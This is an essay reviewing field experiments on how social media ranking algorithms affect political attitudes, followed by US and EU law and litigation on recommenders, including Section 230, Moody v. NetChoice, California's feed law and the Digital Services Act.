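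Facebook's algorithm may have affected people's politics despite the null results. Both studies tested people who already used the platform, one by reducing like-minded content and the other by removing algorithmic ranking. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increased it for ethical reasons, and they warn that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal algorithm during the trial of chronological feeds, so the control group's feed was changing too.

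Gauthier and colleagues found that people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who moved the other way did not shift back. One reason may be that the algorithm had introduced people to new accounts, which they continued to follow after switching it off. By the end of the study, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

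The two groups also differed from the start, because the people who switched the algorithm on had earlier chosen not to use it. They were slightly older and more educated. The result held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

Piccardi and colleagues showed some people about 11 extra hostile posts a day, something the 2023 essay had expressed reluctance to do. A language model rated political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Adding these posts made people feel colder towards the other party by about as much as demoting them made people feel warmer. This is some evidence against the asymmetry that worried Nyhan's team, although the two studies changed different kinds of content.

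This difference in content may also explain why Piccardi and colleagues found effects where the Facebook studies hadn't. Piccardi's team selected posts by what they expressed, while Nyhan's team selected them by who had posted them, so family news and everything else was included. Politics also made up 32% of the posts that Piccardi's participants viewed on X, after the researchers had screened out people who saw almost none, but only 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020.

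The five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge came partly from a competition. One replaced political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Another added news from 95 sources across the political spectrum. On average, the five algorithms lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. Only two had statistically significant effects individually. The one that added news lowered the index by 0.044 standard deviations, and one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones lowered it by 0.042. Part of the average reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

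The commercial results were mixed. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so X's own ranking apparently did not maximize the time these people spent there. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy, news knowledge or well-being. The polarization result would be weak evidence alone, because polarization was one of ten main outcomes and the result was significant only at the 5% level. It is more convincing alongside the similar shift that Piccardi and colleagues found, although their 2.1 degrees refers only to feelings about the other party.

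### Whether any study closes the loop

The research on X by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest. The algorithm changed what people saw, their opinions shifted, and they followed more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to the algorithmic feed. But the new opinions may not have caused the new follows, because people might have followed the accounts just because the algorithm showed them, and changed their minds afterwards. The researchers also didn't measure whether the extra posts shifted opinions any further.

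Hosseinmardi and colleagues directly tested the step from engagement to recommendations. When bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost vanished from YouTube's sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage. None of these studies isolated the step from what people think to what they engage with, so they don't demonstrate the full feedback loop.

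The Facebook data also suggest that what people see may directly affect what they engage with, without first changing what they think. The model lacks this step. People who saw fewer like-minded posts became more likely to engage with each one they did see, and less likely to engage with each post from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in opinion that could have caused this rise in selective exposure.

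### Slow, rare and network effects

Stroud and Tucker, two of the academics involved, acknowledge in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics) that the experiments may have been too short to change attitudes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted twice as long, and Stray and colleagues suspect that this gave users enough time to adapt. It still can't rule out effects that build up over many years. Nyhan and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing newer Facebook users with long-time ones and found no difference, but this is only indirect evidence. The accounts that users kept following on X show one way brief exposure could have lasting consequences.

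An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 subgroup effects, dividing people by characteristics such as ideology and digital literacy, and found none that were significant. But these groups were broad. Only 1.12% of the viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled were dominated by far-right videos. At that rate, an experiment with 10,000 participants would include about 110 such people, split between treatment and control, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

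Network effects are even harder to measure, because an experiment that changes some people's feeds leaves everyone else's unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms would reduce polarization more if a platform applied them to everyone, since politicians and journalists would have a reason to post more constructively. That is plausible, but the test on Weixin Channels shows that an effect can reverse when a whole market gets the new algorithm.

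Researchers can simulate applying a change to every user. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed given to different shares of users. In the simulation, engagement falls on average and spreads more evenly across the accounts that people already follow. These effects come entirely from attention moving between existing connections and don't include changes in what creators post.

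Real experiments may become easier on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build working feeds. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent researchers could randomize what people see there without a company running the study. That could allow longer trials of more algorithms. But a feed that people choose to join would leave most of the network unchanged, so it could not show what happens when everyone's ranking changes at once.

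## Writing rules for recommenders

In their May 2022 essay, Stray and colleagues objected to several bills in the US Congress that used the word "amplification" without defining it precisely. They asked readers to imagine a judge who has access to a platform's internal data and must decide whether the platform amplified, say, a defamatory article. The judge has to rule on the case, while researchers who measure amplification can publish their baseline and let readers dispute it.

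### Three meanings of "amplification"

The judge might take amplification to mean that the article reached more people than it would have under a different algorithm. Researchers could measure this on Twitter because the company had kept some users on a chronological feed. Most platforms have no such group. On YouTube, Spotify or Google News, a chronological list of every new item would be useless, so the judge would have to choose another baseline and have someone simulate it, including how users would have behaved. The judge would also have to decide whether to measure reach by views, clicks or shares, and how much extra reach counts as amplification. The researchers best qualified to testify often work for a platform or with people who do.

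Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform is liable if an article reaches over 10% more people than it would on a chronological feed, and that 108,000 people saw a particular article. One expert simulates a chronological feed that includes posts from groups the users have joined, and the article reaches 100,000 people. Another expert leaves those posts out and gets 90,000. The excess is 8% by the first method and 20% by the second, so the platform's liability depends on whether the hypothetical feed includes group posts.

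Amplifying content can also just mean showing it. The proposed Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act covered the use of a personalized algorithm to make information materially more prominent "with respect to other information". Every personalized feed does this to every item it shows, because each item takes space from another. A law against amplifying some kind of content then becomes a law against the content itself. Platforms might respond by withholding accurate reports on subjects such as incitement to violence. Stray and colleagues quote Daphne Keller, a legal scholar, who thought some amplification laws would be flatly unconstitutional in the US and others might have a narrow path to being upheld.

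Finally, amplification can mean showing people things they didn't ask for, or showing them things for reasons they can't see. The proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act would have exempted search results and rankings that are obvious to a reasonable user, such as sorting by date or number of views. But if someone searches for "politics" and gets conspiracy theories about politicians, it is unclear whether they asked for those results. News recommenders are useful partly because they find stories people didn't know to ask for. The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act raised a similar problem by referring to "information specific to an individual". Read literally, that phrase includes the list of accounts a person follows, so even a chronological feed would count.

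Stray and colleagues suggest that lawmakers instead state what they are trying to achieve:

| Goal | Clearer wording | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Limit harmful content | The item does enough harm to outweigh speech rights, and it reached a stated number of people, or a stated percentage more than under another named system | "Circuit breakers" that make sharing harder, or extra moderation, once a post passes a set reach; liability for "superspreaders" |
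| Give users control | The user did not ask for the item, or could not control whether it appeared | A chronological option; ranking software from other companies; control over the use of personal data |
| Explain the feed | The user does not understand why the item appeared, or the platform does not disclose the reasons | Explanations of recommendations; truth-in-advertising rules; a regulator that sets disclosure standards |

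The authors admit that these wordings still need definitions of "ask" and "control", and somebody would still have to measure the difference between two systems. But legislators would have to settle more of these questions in advance, instead of leaving them to a judge. The circuit breaker looks easiest to apply, because the platform only has to measure how far a post has spread.

### Whether Section 230 covers recommendations

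Section 230 is the 1996 US law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from someone else. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued under the Anti-Terrorism Act because YouTube had allegedly recommended Islamic State videos. The family argued that Section 230 did not protect recommendations.

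Stray was one of six technologists who joined the Center for Democracy & Technology in a brief supporting Google. They argued that displaying content and recommending it are technically the same thing. A typical Facebook user might have more than 1,000 new posts from friends at each login, so Facebook has to choose which to show first. Recommenders are also older than the law, since the GroupLens system was recommending posts on Usenet discussion forums in 1994.

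The family had tried to distinguish search engines, which supply what a user is looking for, from systems that push things at people. The brief argued that when someone searches Spotify for "politics podcast", Spotify still decides which podcasts to list. Perhaps 5% to 40% of top Google results, depending on the query, were personalized using information other than the query. Someone who opens a news app is arguably asking for recommendations without typing anything.

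The Center and the technologists also predicted that platforms facing liability for recommendations would ban whole topics, because no platform can reliably find every illegal post. CHAI's website notice, *Brief of Center for Democracy and Technology and 6 Technologies* (2023), adds that legally distinguishing between types of algorithm would discourage the beneficial new ones CHAI wants to build. CHAI thought liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm.

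The best argument on the other side is that a recommendation is the platform's own speech, which doesn't require any technical difference between display and recommendation. In an earlier case against Facebook, Judge Robert Katzmann had reasoned that a platform that recommends something adds the message that it thinks this particular user will like it. On this view, Section 230 doesn't cover YouTube's judgement that a certain viewer would enjoy an Islamic State video, because it covers only information that comes from others. The Center replied that all publishing carries this kind of message, since a newspaper also recommends a story by putting it on the front page.

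That reply is strong as a reading of the statute, but it fits badly with CHAI's stated aim. If recommending is publishing, Section 230 blocks suits even over recommendations that contributed to harm. The brief points to other remedies, such as privacy and antitrust law and suits against platforms that helped create the content. None of these would obviously help a teenager whose feed kept serving other people's dieting videos. The law can also draw a boundary where there is no natural technical one, as it does with speed limits. The Integrity Institute, which supported neither side, urged the Court to distinguish algorithms by the nature of their recommendations.

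The Supreme Court avoided the question. In May 2023 it ruled in a similar case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that the victims' family had not shown that the platforms aided and abetted terrorism. The Gonzalez family's claims seemed likely to fail for the same reason, so the justices sent the case back without interpreting Section 230.

### The courts since *Moody*

The next major ruling was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and the industry challenged both laws under the First Amendment. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts because they had looked mainly at Facebook's and YouTube's feeds and not at everything else the laws might cover, such as direct messages or Gmail. The majority also said that curating such a feed is expression, much like a newspaper editor's work, and that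 Texas could not force a platform to rebalance the viewpoints it shows.

This gave people suing the platforms a new argument, even though it looked like a victory for the platforms. If a feed is the platform's own expression, it may not count as information someone else provided. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. According to the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak*, a district judge had dismissed the suit in 2022 on the ground that algorithms are tools for publishing. The Third Circuit revived it and suggested that the answer might have been different if the girl had found the video by searching. Stray's brief had called that distinction unworkable.

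The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) had told the Supreme Court in the Florida and Texas cases that a platform's algorithm embodies its editorial judgements. That is compatible with its position in *Gonzalez*. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter exercises its own judgement and also publishes somebody else's words. Section 230 exists to protect online services that do the same, and the Third Circuit's reasoning would greatly narrow that protection.

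These two briefs also explain why the Knight-Georgetown Institute's profile of Thorburn says that three US Supreme Court cases have cited Understanding Recommenders. The cases are *Gonzalez* and the Florida and Texas cases, which the Court decided together in *Moody*. In both briefs, the Center's lawyers cited *How Platform Recommenders Work* and the April 2022 essay on engagement, and Stray himself joined one of them. So the essays gave advocates a usable account of how feeds work, though that is a smaller achievement than persuading a judge. The figures in the majority's introduction to social media in *Moody* come from the case record.

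*Moody* left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", as the JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal points out. Justice Barrett thought the First Amendment protected an algorithm that carried out a human decision to remove certain posts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes her concurrence. Real feeds do some of each, because a value model combines predictions from users' behaviour with weights that reflect the company's aims.

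The question already matters in California, where SB 976 bars platforms from algorithmically recommending posts to minors without a parent's consent. The law exempts some posts, such as those from accounts the user has asked to follow, which avoids one of the problems in the earlier federal bills. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, calling personalized feeds a "mirror" of users' interests (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That description fits the predictions better than the weights. Google, Meta and TikTok were asking an appeals court to block enforcement in September (MediaPost 2026, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*).

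Courts are still working out how *Moody* and Section 230 fit together (Calvert 2026, *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*). Meanwhile, platforms have lost several times in court. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026, in a case about social media addiction, that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will now have to pay for long lawsuits they would eventually win. In Los Angeles, a woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta replied that she was addicted to other people's content, not to its platform.

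In November 2026, New York's highest court voted 4–3 to dismiss lawsuits against companies including Meta, Google and Reddit over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). Survivors and relatives of the people killed had alleged that the companies' products addicted and radicalized the gunman. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on causation rather than Section 230, holding that the murders were not a foreseeable consequence of how the three companies had designed their platforms.

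CHAI's proposed test, whether a platform contributed to harm, would raise the same problem of proof. The experiments on real feeds found small average effects and were too small to detect rare ones, so they give plaintiffs little help. People who sue over harm to themselves may have a stronger case. Goldman (2026) notes in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the majority limited its ruling to cases where the allegedly addictive features harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. Judge Halligan, who voted to dismiss, had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could adequately connect a platform's design to young users' mental health.

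### What platforms could disclose

Much of the evidence about harm sits inside the companies. In their August 2022 essay, Stray and colleagues set out what "transparency" could require them to release:

| Type | What it can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Why a user saw a post and what the platform has inferred about them; what it promotes or demotes | Outsiders have to take the company's word for it |
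| Data | What people saw and how they responded, over time and across groups | Risk to privacy |
| Code | The models and rules that produce the ranking | Helps people manipulate the feed, and explains little alone |
| Research | The effects of changes to the algorithm, from the company's own experiments or work with academics | Outsiders can't check internal results without data |
| Audits | Whether the system does what the company says | Nobody had completed a good example by 2022 |

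Documentation is most useful to an individual. A man who saw an advertisement asking "COMING OUT? NEED HELP?" might reasonably want to know what the platform had inferred about him and what it based that on. For the system as a whole, a company could disclose when it turns on emergency measures, such as around an election. This would have helped readers of the 2020 Facebook trial, because Meta's emergency changes altered the control group's feed.

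Data releases let outsiders check such statements, but the data can be incomplete. Facebook gave academics a large dataset of shared links that turned out to omit about half of its US users. Companies can protect privacy by adding random noise to aggregate figures, but this may make earlier research harder to replicate. Stray and colleagues also warned that privacy can be an excuse for withholding data. They noted that Facebook was neglecting CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. Meta closed it in 2024.

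What a feed shows depends on the posts available to rank as well as on the code, so publishing the code isn't complete disclosure. Suppose a platform's published code doubles the score of local news. A user whose 500 candidate posts include two local stories can see at most two, however large the boost. With the same code, another user with 100 local stories might see almost nothing else. Only data on the users' candidate posts and behaviour would reveal the difference. Published weights become much more informative when researchers can combine them with such data, as the study of values on X showed.

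Even complete data wouldn't show what a feed causes, so Stray and colleagues wanted outside researchers to be able to design and run experiments on the platforms.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has made some of these options law. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. The largest ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, pay for an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to data to study risks to society.

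According to the 2022 essay, auditors would have to assess effects on public health, elections and similar matters, but the law didn't specify how. In practice, the company assesses those risks itself, and the auditor checks whether it has met its legal duties. The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Audits provide the outside check that documentation lacks, but a company that followed the required procedures could pass even if its feed made people more hostile.

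The detailed rules for researchers requesting data that isn't public took effect only in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Stray and colleagues also wanted researchers to be able to change people's feeds, but the new rules only let them request data.

The right to a feed without profiling is a rule about ranking itself and resembles the chronological option in the 2022 essay. It probably has limited benefit because few people change their settings, and the chronological feeds in the 2020 trial contained more untrustworthy content.

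### *Better Feeds*

The essays on law and transparency mostly listed options and their problems. *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends a particular combination of options, grouped under design transparency, user choices and defaults, and assessments of long-term impact. Its 16 authors include Stray, Thorburn, Narayanan and Iyer.

The authors want platforms to disclose the data and weights their recommenders use and how they measure success. They also want users to have a choice of feeds, including at least one designed for long-term value, meaning what people would want on reflection and not just what they click on. Minors would get such a feed by default. This goes further than the essays' chronological option because it calls for a better algorithm instead of a simpler one, and teenagers wouldn't have to find a setting to get it. But somebody would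 have to check that a feed labelled as serving long-term value actually did so, and platforms have an incentive to define the term loosely.

The proposal for long-term assessment partly deals with this. Platforms would withhold algorithm changes from some users for long periods, compare them with everyone else, and publish the aggregate results. Twitter's chronological group worked in much the same way, but Twitter created it and let researchers use it voluntarily. Under *Better Feeds*, lawmakers could require such experiments. They would produce evidence on slow effects, which data access alone can't supply. Like Twitter's comparison, though, they would probably understate effects that spread between users.
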